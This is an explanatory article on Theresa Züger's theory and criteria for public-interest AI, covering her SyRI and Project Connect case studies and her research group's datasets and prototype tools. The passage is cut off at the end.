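# Theresa Züger on public-interest AI and its governance

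## Who Theresa Züger is and what she means by the public interest

Theresa Züger is a researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin who studies how artificial intelligence could serve the public. She argues that an AI system does so only if its makers justify it openly to citizens, it serves equality, the people it affects help to shape it, and outsiders can check it. Companies, governments and charities describe many of their projects as "AI for good", but in her view a good cause is not enough. She takes the idea behind her test from political theory and law, where scholars have long debated the "public interest".

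### From civil disobedience to AI

Züger studied protest before she turned to AI. She took a master's degree in theatre, film and television studies, with German studies and philosophy, at the University of Cologne, and a doctorate in media studies at Humboldt University in Berlin in 2017. Her dissertation, *Reload Disobedience*, deals with digital forms of civil disobedience. In *Disobey 2.0* (2014), an HIIG blog post written while she was a doctoral student, Züger defined civil disobedience as principled, intentional law-breaking that aims to influence a law or a policy. She argued that digital protest had outgrown the traditional picture of citizens confronting their own government, because people from many countries gather online around a shared concern. She therefore wanted "civil" to refer to membership in civil society, whatever a person's nationality. One of her cases was Aaron Swartz,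 the American activist who faced up to 35 years in prison for downloading four million research articles. She wrote that many of the new forms of protest tried to widen participation, through access to knowledge or a say in political decisions.

In *Re-thinking civil disobedience* (2013), Züger criticised WikiLeaks for its internal secrecy and its reliance on Julian Assange as sole decision-maker, and advised activists to keep to the principles they fight for. She later made much the same demands of people who build AI for a good cause.

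Between her doctorate and her AI research, Züger directed the office of the commission that wrote Germany's third report on civic engagement, according to *Third Civic Engagement Report* by Hofmann, Züger and colleagues. An independent commission writes such a report for the German family ministry in each legislative period, and HIIG housed the office for the third. HIIG's *The Third Engagement Report* describes that edition, which the commission handed over in 2020 and which covers young people's engagement in the digital age.

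In October 2020 Züger began leading a research group called Public Interest AI, funded by the Federal Ministry for Education and Research. In the group's final report, *Abschlussbericht “Public Interest AI”*, she describes its task as producing a concept of the public interest definite enough for people to judge AI applications by it. In *Public Interest AI*, an August 2023 blog post for HIIG, she looked forward to five more years of work on making such AI a real alternative to commercial projects. But the group applied for an extension at no extra cost in March 2024, was refused in July and ended on 30 September. Her HIIG staff profile, *Theresa Züger, Dr*, now lists it under completed projects.

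Züger stayed at the institute and, according to HIIG's *Bio Theresa Züger* (May 2026), is Head of Research for its work on societal values, transformation and AI. She also heads its AI & Society Lab, which connects AI researchers with people outside academia, and leads Impact AI, a project that assesses what AI projects do for the common good and sustainability.

### One road, five verdicts

"AI for the public", an article Züger wrote with Hadi Asghari, the group's postdoctoral researcher, sets out the theory behind all this. It came out online in 2022 and in print in 2023. Züger and Asghari argued that the many AI ethics guidelines largely agreed on values such as fairness and transparency but left large gaps on how to put those values into practice and who should check. The guidelines also put most of the responsibility on engineers and seldom asked whether anyone should use AI on a given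 problem at all. Züger and Asghari proposed to look less at lists of values and more at how a community decides, and they used public interest theory to do this.

Barry Bozeman, an American scholar of public administration, sorts theories of the public interest into families in *Public Values and Public Interest* (2007). In normative accounts, the public interest is an ethical standard for judging policies, one that exists apart from the sum of private interests. In consensualist accounts, it lies in the interests of the majority, and voting is a good way to discover it. Process accounts include an aggregative version, in which the public interest is the greatest good of the greatest number; a pluralist version, in which it comes out of competition between groups; and a procedural version, in which it comes from fair procedure and the reconciliation of interests.

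These can give different answers to the same question. Züger and Asghari mention software that predicts traffic flows for city planners. As an invented example, suppose such software recommends a new through road in a city of 100,000 adults. The road would save 55,000 drivers two minutes a day each. But 10,000 residents without cars would each lose fifteen minutes a day, because they would lose a crossing and the bus stop they use to get to a clinic. The remaining 35,000 adults would notice no difference.

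On the consensualist account, the city holds a vote, the drivers win and the road goes ahead. An aggregative official who counts only minutes finds 110,000 saved and 150,000 lost, and rejects the road, but would approve it if each driver saved three minutes, for a total of 165,000. A normative official might start from the standard that everyone should be able to reach a doctor without a car, and would then reject the road even at three minutes per driver. On the pluralist account, the outcome depends on who has organised. If the hauliers have a lobbyist and the bus passengers do not, the road probably gets built, perhaps with the crossing kept as a concession. On the procedural account, there is no verdict until the city has established whether everyone with a stake has had a fair hearing.

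The labels are not standard. *Pursuing the public interest*, a guide from the New Zealand Public Service Commission, uses "consensualist" for the view that the public interest is more than the sum or average of private interests, which is very different from majority rule. The guide also points out that majoritarians and pluralists both treat people's interests as fixed, so on either view the drivers still want their two minutes at the end of the process.

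### Held and Bozeman on who decides

Virginia Held, an American philosopher, looked for a formula for the public interest in *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970) and did not find one. For Held, an interest is more than a want, because anyone who asserts an interest also asserts that it can be justified. Judging what is in the public interest therefore means weighing the justifications people offer, case by case. Held concluded that the term can be used meaningfully only where a political system, however primitive, has a method for deciding between competing claims. So a company that announces that its product is in the public interest has at most made a claim, which someone else has to judge.

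Züger adopts Bozeman's definition of the public interest as the outcomes that best serve the long-run survival and well-being of a community seen as a public. This definition is normative because it sets a standard that a majority could fail to meet. Bozeman combines it with a procedural view of how to find out what meets the standard in a given case, and he adds that the answer can change within a single case as conditions change. A road or an AI system that was in the public interest when the city approved it may not be ten years later. Züger's version of the procedural view, given in HIIG's 2023 post, is that the people affected by an issue must negotiate the public interest publicly each time.

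The two halves are not fully consistent. If the public interest is whatever outcome best serves a community in the long run, a team of experts could identify it by skill or luck, and a well-run assembly could get it wrong. Yet Züger and Asghari write that no team of developers, however skilled or diverse, can determine the public interest, and that this is true by definition. That follows only if deliberation is part of what makes an outcome in the public interest. Bozeman mostly makes the weaker claim that fair procedure is a way of getting closer to an ideal. On that reading, developers who consult nobody might still be right, but the rest of us would have little reason to believe them, which is probably enough for Züger's purposes.

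### Dewey's citizens, who can change their minds

Bozeman took much of his procedure from the American philosopher John Dewey, particularly from *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey defined a public as the people an activity affects indirectly but seriously. He wanted them to investigate their common problems somewhat as scientists do, by experiment and open debate. He expected each participant to come with an open mind, listen to the others and accept that they may be misinformed, possibly even about their own interests.

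Deliberation in Züger's work means discussion in which the people concerned give reasons, listen and may change their views. Unlike a vote, it can change the interests people start with. Drivers in the invented city may not know that the bus stop is the only practical way to the clinic, and bus passengers may not know that the new road would take lorries off a street beside a school. Once both groups know both facts, they may support a slower road that keeps the stop, which nobody had proposed on the first day. Bozeman calls this social learning.

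Dewey admitted that no society had fully managed it, and he knew that ideology, false information, official secrecy and economic power can mislead a public. He thought democracies eventually correct their mistakes, provided that debate stays open-minded and transparent. That is a demanding condition, because secrecy and economic power would also close down debate. Züger and Asghari therefore make participation and openness to outside checking central to their own proposal.

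### Feintuck's case for equality

A fair procedure can still harm a minority. The drivers could listen with open minds for a month and then vote to remove the bus stop. The part of the theory that addresses this problem comes from Mike Feintuck, a British legal scholar. In *'The Public Interest' in Regulation* (2004), he traced the term through several centuries of British and American law. In seventeenth-century England, people associated it with protecting private property against the Crown and Parliament. In the twentieth century, the US Federal Communications Commission linked it closely to antitrust policy and used it against dominant economic interests. It has also helped organisations such as Greenpeace gain standing, the right to bring a case to court.

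Feintuck concluded that the public interest should act as a counterweight to the most powerful groups in society, and that its underlying value is equality of citizenship. He warned against reducing the concept to procedural requirements, because courts and regulators can use it to interpret law only if it refers openly to the democratic values it is meant to serve.

The history does not prove Feintuck's thesis. Protecting property owners from the Crown restrained a dominant power, but it is an odd example of equal citizenship. The thesis is more convincing as a proposal about what the concept should do in a democracy than as a summary of how lawyers have used it.

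Züger and Asghari then extend equality to all human beings, because AI systems also affect people who are not citizens of the country that runs them. They cite Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which everyone is born free and equal in dignity and rights. The extension is reasonable, but it is their own, since Feintuck's argument depends on membership in a political community, which human rights do not require.

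### What the theory requires

Züger and Asghari derive three requirements from these writers and expand them into a longer list of criteria for AI systems in the same article.

The idea of public justification comes from Held and Bozeman. Anyone who wants to use AI on a public problem owes citizens reasons they can accept, and should be able to ground those reasons in a constitution, laws or widely shared opinions. The reasons must also point to something other than a private interest.

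The equality requirement comes from Feintuck. A system must at least not harm equality or human rights, and at best it advances them.

The idea of deliberation comes from Dewey, through Bozeman's work. Citizens bring their differing interests into public discussion and, where possible, help design what they are discussing.

None of these would be enough alone. A patient, well-informed majority might still choose the road, which equality rules out. Deliberation brings out facts, like the one about the clinic, that a sincerely egalitarian planner could miss from an office. And without a stated justification, citizens have nothing definite to argue with.

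### Is the term too vague to use?

Critics have complained about the vagueness of "the public interest" since at least 1908, when the American political scientist Arthur Bentley published *The Process of Government*. Around 1960, Glendon Schubert, Frank Sorauf and Anthony Downs questioned whether the concept was useful in political practice. If the term has no fixed meaning, a mayor can use it to argue for a road, an opponent can use it to argue against the same road, and a third person has no way to tell who is right.

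Some people are also suspicious of the word "public". *The Public Interest*, an article in legal theory, describes their resistance to the idea of an entity called "The Public" that stands above individuals and to which they must sacrifice their own interests. Bozeman's definition doesn't require such an entity, because it refers only to a community that people regard as a public. But it still allows the community's long-run well-being to override what some members want.

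Züger and Asghari answer the objection that the public interest is too vague by drawing on the political theorist Richard Flathman, who argued that ambiguity is a weak reason to throw out a political concept. Justice and democracy are also impossible to measure fully, and nobody has ever achieved them completely, yet hardly anyone proposes to give them up. Züger and Asghari think some vagueness even helps, because it lets each society and generation work out the concept again. They add that the public interest has guided lawmakers and administrators for centuries.

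Other defenders of the term make more modest claims for it. The encyclopedia article *Public Interest* treats it as shorthand that directs attention beyond immediate and selfish concerns. A passage quoted in *Realizing the public interest* treats it as a discipline for decision-makers, who should examine all preferences impartially and remember that they may have overlooked some. King, Chilton and Roberts (2010) make a stronger claim in *Reflections on Defining the Public Interest*. They accept that scholars still dispute the definition, but hold that an identifiable public interest exists and that constitutional principles define and limit what administrators owe to it.

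The comparison with justice and democracy shows that the concept need not be dropped, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to apply it. Courts reach judgments and elections produce winners even though scholars disagree about what justice and democracy are. So the comparison holds where similar institutions can decide what is in the public interest, which was Held's point. A city planning a road has a council and courts, but a charity running an AI tool in eight countries may have no body above it that can decide whether its justification is good enough or whether it has consulted the right people. The argument from the concept's long use is weaker still, because a slogan can last for centuries by meaning something different to everyone.

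Züger's three requirements narrow the gap mainly by ruling projects out. Two assessors with quite different politics can agree that a project fails if it has offered no public reasons, has worsened an existing inequality or has never spoken to the people it affects. They may well disagree about a project that has made a decent attempt at all three requirements. Züger and Asghari left the hardest part of that judgement, how much deliberation is enough and of what kind, to further research.

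## Six criteria for AI that serves the public interest

In "AI for the public", Züger and Asghari turned the theory's three requirements (public justification, equality and deliberation) into criteria for people who build AI. Two more criteria deal with AI as a technology. Developers must build in technical safeguards, and they must open the system to validation so that third parties can check whether it does what its makers promised. In "Introduction to the special issue on AI systems for the public interest" (2024), Züger and Asghari added sustainability as a sixth criterion.

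### Should anyone use AI here at all?

Züger and Asghari want a procedure in which citizens can hear the reasons for an AI system, argue about them and later check the results. They share most of the values in the AI ethics guidelines, but they don't think engineers can secure the public interest by building those values into a system. An engineer usually starts work after somebody else has decided to use AI. She can make a fraud detector flag men and women at equal rates, for example, but she can't decide whether a city should look for fraud with software or simplify a form that honest people keep filling in wrongly.

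The question of whether to use AI comes first because everything else depends on the answer. A system can be accurate and protect data well but still lack a purpose. And if a city consults its residents after signing the contract, they can discuss only the details, not whether to use the system at all.

To justify a system publicly, its makers must therefore explain how it will help solve the problem and why it is better than the alternatives. Züger and Asghari admit that nobody can fully answer the second question in advance, but they want the makers to try their best before anyone spends the money. They also think that, for many functions in society, automation has no public justification. They agree with Alison Powell, who argued in *Undoing Optimization* (2021) for a right to "minimal viable datafication". Powell prefers ways of making decisions that may look more expensive but leave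 room for different kinds of knowledge, let data decay and give people a chance to take part.

Many developers don't explain how their systems serve the public interest. Züger and Asghari observed that a "gut feeling" of contributing to society often seemed to be enough for developers, and that people often used the lack of a universal definition of the public interest as a reason to give no definition or criteria. Anyone can then claim to serve the public interest without giving reasons that critics could dispute.

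### Can a business serve the public interest?

Züger and Asghari exclude AI projects whose main aim is profit, even harmless ones that follow ethical guidelines and benefit society. They acknowledge that some economists, such as Timo Meynhardt, count profitability as a contribution to the public interest. They reply by citing well-known market failures: monopolists overcharge, companies have little reason to build roads and schools for everyone, and polluters leave others to bear the damage. They add that equality often conflicts with profit, and that a profit motive often hinders real participation.

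Market failures show that profit and the public interest can diverge, but not that they always do. Suppose a company sells software that reads letters aloud to blind people, and the company consults its customers and opens its records to auditors. It might do very well by Bozeman's definition of the public interest, which is about outcomes. Züger and Asghari would still exclude it if its owners mainly wanted to make money.

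The exclusion is easier to defend as a precaution. Owners who need a return may drop the least profitable customers when money is short, and the customers can't stop them. In a footnote, Züger and Asghari similarly ask for funding models that protect a project from conflicts between profit and the public interest. They suggest non-profit companies and commons, in which a community looks after a shared resource.

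Züger and Asghari noted that public funding often lasts only a few years, after which funders expect the market to take over. A project could pass the test at its launch and later have to become a business to survive.

### Equality is more than an unbiased model

Engineers often test for bias by comparing a system's results across groups. In Züger and Asghari's example, a Facebook newsfeed that showed every group equal amounts of misinformation and manipulative advertising would be unbiased in this technical sense. It would still fail to serve equality in their view, because they also compare the users' position with that of the advertisers and of Facebook, which alone designs and runs the feed.

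They take another example from Os Keyes and Cynthia Bennett, who wrote about using computer vision to diagnose autism. Even if developers corrected the bias in their training data, which come from existing diagnoses, the machine would still add technical authority to the doctor's medical authority, and the patient's own account would count for even less.

This follows from Feintuck's idea that the public interest should counterbalance dominant groups. An AI system can give these groups more power even when it works perfectly, so assessing its effect on equality may lead to a decision not to build it. This assessment is also harder than a bias test, because an engineer can calculate error rates for two groups, but there is no agreed measure of a platform's power over its users.

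### Who gets a say

Züger and Asghari hold that no development team can determine the public interest alone, so developers have to find the people concerned and listen to them. These people include direct users, those whose data trained the system, and everyone affected, even indirectly, by decisions based on it. For software that predicts traffic, they include the city's planners and any group of road users whom a new layout might put at a lasting disadvantage.

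They leave the form open, suggesting options including town hall meetings, surveys, interviews, conversations with individual citizens and online documentation. Whatever the form, people should be able to raise the concerns they think matter and contact the makers directly. Online documentation fits this requirement only loosely, because it informs people but does not by itself let them be heard.

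Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). An organisation does this when it uses participation to hide that it is taking from people more than working with them. A developer may build existing inequalities into the system by relying on anecdotes from a few people, or may hold workshops and ignore the recommendations. Sloane and colleagues want developers to treat participants as experts in their own field, communicate with them regularly and build trust.

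Züger and Asghari accept the warning and add that even well-meaning developers find it hard to turn the results of a discussion into software. But they set no minimum for participation. An assessor could at least ask what the makers changed because of the people they consulted. If the makers changed nothing, the first design may have been right or the consultation may have been for show. A written record of the recommendations would help the assessor tell which.

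### Safeguards and outside checks

Technical failures can remove the justification for a system. Suppose a fraud detector screens 100,000 households, 1,000 of which are cheating. It catches 90 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest households. It flags 900 cheats and 4,950 honest households, so about 85 per cent of the flagged households are honest. A ministry that had promised to find fraudsters would have to explain why the results justified the intrusion, which it could do only if it knew these figures. Züger and Asghari want developers to document the sources and flaws of their data.

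They connect privacy with deliberation because people need privacy to live autonomously, and autonomy to work out freely with others what the public interest is. Compliance with data protection law is the minimum. For safety and security, they advise makers to monitor failures and harms, since a malfunction or security hole can cancel the promised benefit. They call these suggestions preliminary and leave the detail to later work.

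Züger and Asghari give two reasons to let outsiders examine an AI system. The first is that even careful developers can miss problems. For example, if inspectors search mostly in places a model flags, they will find most of their cases there, and those cases will seem to confirm the model's predictions. The second is that anyone who claims to run an AI system in the public interest should document their decisions so that citizens can inspect them later, as parliaments and officials do in a democracy.

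They prefer "openness to validation" to the usual demands for transparency and explainability, because makers can meet those demands with disconnected pieces of information. A ministry could publish its code and explain every decision, and citizens might still not know whether fraud had gone down. Validation means comparing the system's outcome with the justification for it. Where privacy or intellectual property rules out open code and data, the makers should defend the exception and offer another way to check the system. Critics also need a direct way to reach someone who can change the system or stop its use.

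### The environmental cost

In 2022, Züger and Asghari treated environmental harm as a matter of equality between generations. By 2024 they had made sustainability a separate criterion because it is closely connected to people's long-term survival and well-being. Sustainability now makes up half of the framework for Züger's audits.

The 2022 article cites a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued that a model should add enough public value to justify its computing costs and environmental damage. On that view, a valuable system may use more electricity than a trivial one. Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute went further in the 2024 special issue, arguing that sustainable AI cannot exist under today's conditions. If he is right and sustainability is a strict condition, no current AI system serves the public interest. Züger and Asghari invited his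 article and considered its position legitimate, but wrote that they might be somewhat more optimistic. They gave no scale for weighing the benefits against the damage.

### SyRI, the Dutch fraud detector

Züger and Asghari applied their original five criteria to two real systems. One, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), was a Dutch government tool for detecting benefit, allowance and tax fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) gives the fullest account of how it worked.

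Public bodies such as municipalities and the tax administration asked the minister of social affairs to run a SyRI project. They could pool 17 categories of data, including taxes, debts, housing, education and health insurance. A separate agency replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the files through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for improbable ones, and flagged any case above a cut-off as a potential hit. The agency then decoded the hits, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decided who deserved investigation. A "risk report" on a person could stay in a register for two years, and the government had no duty to tell that person.

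Nobody disputed the system's aim. The state put welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros, the claimants did not contest the figure, and the court agreed there was a pressing need to act. Both houses of parliament had passed the law. Someone who equates the public interest with majority decision could have concluded from this that the system served the public interest.

Züger and Asghari did not, because parliament had discussed SyRI only briefly and the ministry had not involved citizens or civil society organisations. The ministry also kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would change their behaviour if they knew it. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the law on SyRI breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It called the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared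 that the relevant provisions had no binding effect.

### What the court did and did not find

Züger and Asghari are wrong to write that the courts found SyRI's focus on poor neighbourhoods discriminatory. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what officials called problem districts, and The Hague District Court said that this does not necessarily breach Article 8. The court did see a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for instance with low income or an immigrant background, but it could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk because the state had not disclosed the model.

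They also write that SyRI did not work, and that in the court's view it therefore invaded privacy for no public benefit. The claimants argued that the projects had produced no results, but the court rejected their argument that the law therefore met no pressing need. It said the state did not have to prove SyRI's effectiveness beforehand, and that SyRI was not an unsuitable instrument for its purpose. The judgment is not evidence that SyRI was useless, though it may well have been, and the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty also criticised it on that ground.

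Züger and Asghari are only partly right that the court disagreed with the government's argument for keeping the model secret from fraudsters. The court would not accept a secret model without other legal safeguards to compensate, but it also refused to order the state to disclose the model to the claimants.

The real SyRI judgment supports openness to validation better than the article's version does. Nobody outside the government could establish whether SyRI discriminated, so nobody could say whether it met the equality criterion. The court also objected that no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. Each participating agency checked only whether its own data were necessary.

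### Deliberation or a lawsuit?

Züger and Asghari believe that SyRI would have avoided its fate if the ministry had followed their criteria, though they call this a hypothesis to test. There is some reason to doubt it, because official criticism years before SyRI changed only the investigators' method. In 2005 officials launched a forerunner called Waterproof, which used water consumption to check the living situation of benefit recipients in 65 municipalities. When the Dutch data protection authority criticised it, investigators responded by building a new technical environment, known as the "black box", and went on linking files.

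It took a lawsuit to stop SyRI. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that citizens need this kind of power to challenge decisions, and that deliberation is no substitute for it. Whoever organises a deliberation chooses the participants and the agenda, and a consensus can hide that somebody was left out. Cohen and Suzor write mainly about companies, and cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow questions, and seldom on which problems to work on.

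They name three conditions for effective challenge. People must be able to organise, power must be spread over several bodies that check one another, and critics need information that does not come only from those they criticise. The SyRI claimants had the first two. The court turned away two individual citizens because they could not show a concrete link between SyRI and their own lives, but it heard the civil rights groups. It was also independent of the ministry. The groups lacked inside information, but won anyway because the court counted the secrecy against the state.

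Züger and Asghari partly provide for this. Their validation criterion includes a channel to the people in charge, and they wrote in 2024 that AI development must allow contestation. But a channel, unlike a court, leaves the decision with the people being criticized. Cohen and Suzor's conditions also depend largely on laws and institutions that no project team can create. A charity, for example, can publish its records but can't give its critics the right to sue.

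Lawsuits come late, though. The judgment on SyRI came six years after the law took effect in January 2014, and by then the government had used the system in several districts. An open discussion in 2013 would have been better for everyone, if the ministry had been willing to consider dropping the plan.

### Project Connect, the school map

Züger and Asghari use UNICEF's Project Connect as their positive example. UNICEF wanted to locate the world's schools and find out which had internet access, because many governments had poor records or none. According to Development Seed's *Project Connect Docs*, a machine-learning model searched high-resolution satellite images of eight countries, including Kenya, Niger and Uzbekistan, with people checking along the way. When Züger and Asghari wrote, the project had added accurate locations for 23,100 schools.

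The case for using AI is fairly strong. *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (2024) gives the example of Kenya, where only about 7,000 of an estimated 33,000 schools had GPS coordinates. Schools usually have features that a model can recognise from above, and searching a whole country by eye would take far more work.

The project has since grown into Giga Maps, run by Giga, a partnership between UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union. According to Giga's *It began with a question*, the map now shows more than 2.2 million schools in 140 countries. Giga's *Mapping* explains that the map combines official records with open sources such as OpenStreetMap, and that Giga uses machine learning with selected governments to improve their data, so the total is not a count of schools found by AI. Giga's *Improving school location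 accuracy for connectivity* reports that in Djibouti, Giga and the education ministry mapped more than 80 per cent of schools and then used AI predictions for schools with missing coordinates. Using AI only where records are incomplete is probably a better answer to "why AI?" than the original plan to scan whole countries.

On equality, Züger and Asghari credit the project with giving others the data they need to extend internet access. Schools on the map benefit only if someone then connects them. As one sign of practical use, Giga quotes a deputy education minister in Honduras who said that the ministry uses the map to check the service it gets from internet providers.

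The project is weakest on deliberation. Züger and Asghari praised its detailed public information and contact details, and they saw a kind of co-design in its work with ministries and telecoms companies. But they could not easily tell whether or how affected citizens had a meaningful say. This is still unclear. Giga describes working with governments, regulators and industry, and local partners lead some of the on-site checks, but a parent who thinks the village school needs a second teacher before broadband may have nobody to tell.

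Project Connect did well on openness. It published its data and a peer-reviewed paper, used an open-source tool, and had policies to protect children's data. Its team also answered Züger and Asghari's questions at once. But Züger and Asghari judged the project from its own documents and contact with its staff, whereas SyRI's opponents had spent nearly two years in court looking for that system's faults. Züger and Asghari also chose one system that a court had already struck down and one that appeared to be a success. Applying the criteria to a project whose outcome is still unknown would be a harder test.

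## What real projects and her group's own tools showed

Züger and Asghari had tried their criteria on two well-known systems. The group needed a detailed list of public-interest AI projects to learn what other people were building, but nobody had one. The researchers first asked teams to describe their projects, then looked for more projects.

### Thirty-four volunteers

In December 2022 HIIG opened publicinterest.ai, a website with a world map of projects, an index of organisations in the field and the group's criteria, which already included sustainability. According to HIIG's *When does an AI serve the public interest?* (2022), anyone could submit a project, but for it to appear on the map, the people behind it had to fill in a survey about its aims and methods. HIIG hoped the answers would also show how they understood their own projects.

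In her final report, Züger counts 34 projects that completed the survey. They include SeaClear, whose robots find and collect rubbish on the seabed, and VFRAME, which uses computer vision to help human rights groups analyse conflict zones.

The 34 projects on the map volunteered, so they can't represent the field, and each described itself. Most are in Europe. In June 2025, Züger told Sarah-Indra Jungblut of the online magazine RESET that this was due to her group's own location, since language barriers and distance had made it harder to reach projects elsewhere. The map is useful for finding examples, but not for working out where public-interest AI is common.

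### A longer list with a lower bar

Between 2022 and the end of 2024, the group also searched for projects itself. Züger, Asghari and Lübbert (2025) describe the result in *Public Interest AI Projects Dataset*. They included a project if it served the public interest in Bozeman's sense and profit was not its core aim. This minimal definition did not require a project to justify its use of AI, consult anybody or open its records.

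They asked their professional contacts for projects, followed up referrals and checked each suggestion against the definition. They also entered fixed phrases in a search engine, read the first 20 results and followed the links on those pages two levels deep. They did this in private browser windows, without logging in, so that their own history would not affect the results. HIIG's *Artificial intelligence with purpose* (2025) acknowledges that a user's device and location may still affect them, which means nobody can repeat the search exactly.

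Züger's team recorded 14 details for each project, including its owner, country, main funder and technology. Two people matched each project to one or two of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, or to an extra category if it fitted none. The projects' subjects range from organ donation to food waste. The team relied mostly on what the projects had published online, and calls its entries on technology a "best guess".

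Their datasheet gives no total number of projects and no counts by field, country or funder. They planned to publish an analysis in 2025. The team calls the collection the largest it knows of but not a representative sample, so such counts would need careful interpretation. For instance, a high share of German projects might only reflect the contacts of a Berlin institute.

A more serious gap is that none of the 14 columns records whether a project's code is open or whether the people it affects had a say. A researcher can use the dataset to find health projects, but not to count how many meet Züger's own criteria. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a map of participatory AI projects, is stricter on participation. It leaves out any project whose claims about participation are only aspirational or that is documented only in press releases.

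### Ninety-eight claims to serve democracy

In July 2026 Züger and two colleagues published a further collection, of 98 projects whose creators say they use AI to serve democracy. According to HIIG's *Can AI strengthen democracy?* (2026), some were in the earlier dataset, and others came from a French-led initiative called Democratic Commons, web searches and personal contacts. The Paris Peace Forum had also selected 50 projects from 770 applications to a call for public-good AI, and the team judged that 24 of those were connected to democracy.

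This time the researchers required only that a project claim to serve democracy, and they say they can neither confirm nor deny any effect. The datasheet for the earlier collection had described its entries as projects "for the public interest", although the team had mostly read websites then too. The newer wording is better because it doesn't present a project's claims about itself as fact.

Many of the 98 projects process language, for example to summarise group discussions or detect misinformation. One of the more ambitious experiments in this field was Gaitana, an AI avatar that members of the Zenú Indigenous community created for Colombia's March 2026 elections. It represented two human candidates who had promised to leave their legislative decisions to a platform that would gather opinions and build consensus in the community. Neither won a seat, so the plan was never tested in office.

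Züger and her colleagues often could not tell from a website whether a project was still running. They noticed that projects tended to wind down once their funding ended, but they did not count the closures. They suggested that somebody revisit the list in a year.

### When the grant runs out

In their 2024 special issue, Züger and Asghari observed that many projects never got beyond early research or a prototype, and that short public grants added to the difficulty. These were their impressions after four years in the field, and they did not quantify them.

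Some of their earlier evidence came from Civic Coding, a network that three German ministries set up to support AI for the common good. For a 2022 study under its name, Züger and colleagues questioned experts. According to HIIG's policy paper on the study, the experts saw the common good as a counterweight to private interests and the logic of the market, much as Feintuck does, but disagreed about whether "artificial intelligence" was a good term. People who already work on public-interest AI are inclined to agree with Feintuck's view, so their agreement is weak support for it, but they are better placed to describe practical obstacles.

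Civic Coding (2023) lists several of these in a short study of German funding. Applicants often have to contribute a large share of the cost themselves, and the programmes may not match what they want to do. Few programmes are open to all subjects. Funders also tend to pay for projects and not for the structures that would keep innovations going, so a charity can win a grant to build a tool but have nobody to fix it later.

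AI hype also affects funding. With four colleagues, Züger wrote *Handling the hype* (2023), an article on what that hype means for public-interest technology projects. Two years later, she told RESET that governments should support a genuine ecosystem for public-interest AI "beyond the hype".

### Simba, which simplifies German

The group built two tools to try out its criteria. One of them, Simba, simplifies German text. A 2018 University of Hamburg study found that about 12 per cent of German-speaking adults in Germany can read and write simple sentences at most. The group's own research found that public authorities, schools and scientific institutes often publish web pages that these readers can't follow.

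HIIG's *From theory to practice and back again* (2024), by the group's researcher Freya Hewett, describes how the two parts of Simba work. A writer can paste a text into a web app and get back a version with shorter sentences, easier words and sometimes an added explanation of how two ideas are connected. A reader can install a browser extension that summarises web pages in simpler language.

Both parts use Llama-3, a language model from Meta. The team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on their own examples of simplified text, using an efficient method to limit emissions. They then evaluated the output themselves. Hewett writes that they did so to ensure fair working conditions for the people who marked up the texts.

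Researchers can judge whether a sentence is shorter and keeps its meaning, but they can't easily judge whether someone who struggles with reading now understands it. This matters most for the extension, because its summaries leave things out. If a summary of a page about housing benefit omits the deadline, it is less useful to the reader even though it is easier to read.

Before building Simba, the team talked to experts and consulted a group of researchers with experience of disability and discrimination. Later they exchanged ideas with organisations and potential users. Hewett writes that a more participatory design would have been difficult for a small team because of the cost of involving users and the complexity of the design work. She concludes that justification, safeguards, openness to validation and collaboration matter for a project of any size, but that expectations about participation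 and sustainability should depend on its scale and resources.

This is a sensible lesson from practice, but it conflicts with the group's theory that no development team can determine the public interest alone. If participation is optional for small teams, many of the projects in the group's datasets could skip it, and so could a company that starts with a small team. Hewett's argument is a better case for making participation cheaper than for making it optional. Ten paid afternoons with people who have difficulty reading would show whether the summaries help, even though they would fall short of full co-design.

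### Claimspotting, which filters Telegram

Claimspotting is for journalists who check facts. Its developer, the doctoral researcher Sami Nenno, started with the theoretical question of which sentences make a claim to truth that somebody could check. He published a dataset for training models to recognise such claims. According to HIIG's project page, the next steps were to train a model to classify claims that may contain disinformation, study how fact-checks affect readers, and develop a tool in discussion with newsrooms. The tool monitors the messaging service Telegram and picks out possible misinformation, and people then decide what is false.

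Züger's final report contains no figures for the time that Claimspotting saves or the claims it misses. Suppose a newsroom follows channels with 10,000 messages a day, 100 of which contain a false claim worth checking. A filter that passes on 500 messages, including 80 of those 100, saves the journalists 95 per cent of their reading. But it misses the other 20, and the journalists won't know unless someone regularly reads a sample of the rejected messages.

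The choice of problem was partly due to chance. The group had planned a computer vision project with Wheelmap, a map of wheelchair-accessible places, but a doctoral researcher left and the replacement brought a new subject. This is normal in research, but it differs from the process that Züger and Asghari recommend, which starts with a public need.

### What the final report admits

New partners for the two tools, Simba and Claimspotting, were not ready to work with the group until June 2024, four months before its funding ended. When the ministry refused to extend the project, the group asked it to cancel €59,669.92 set aside for partners outside academia. Züger admits that the group could have evaluated and developed both tools more intensively with partners, and that it had to scale down its plans to spread the results.

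Hewett observes that research projects often measure success more by academic papers than by practical output. Her own group, which had produced 23 publications by then, is a fair example.

Züger's report mentions work with the broadcaster Deutsche Welle on Claimspotting, and hopes of bringing Simba to the German Red Cross and the Protestant welfare organisation Diakonie. HIIG's project page still directs visitors to publicinterest.ai to explore the prototypes. But the link doesn't show that anyone maintains them, and HIIG now lists Hewett as a former researcher and Nenno as an associate. The large follow-up grant, a five-year fellowship from the Volkswagen Foundation, funds research on how to evaluate AI projects, not maintenance of the two tools.

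### Who gains from open source?

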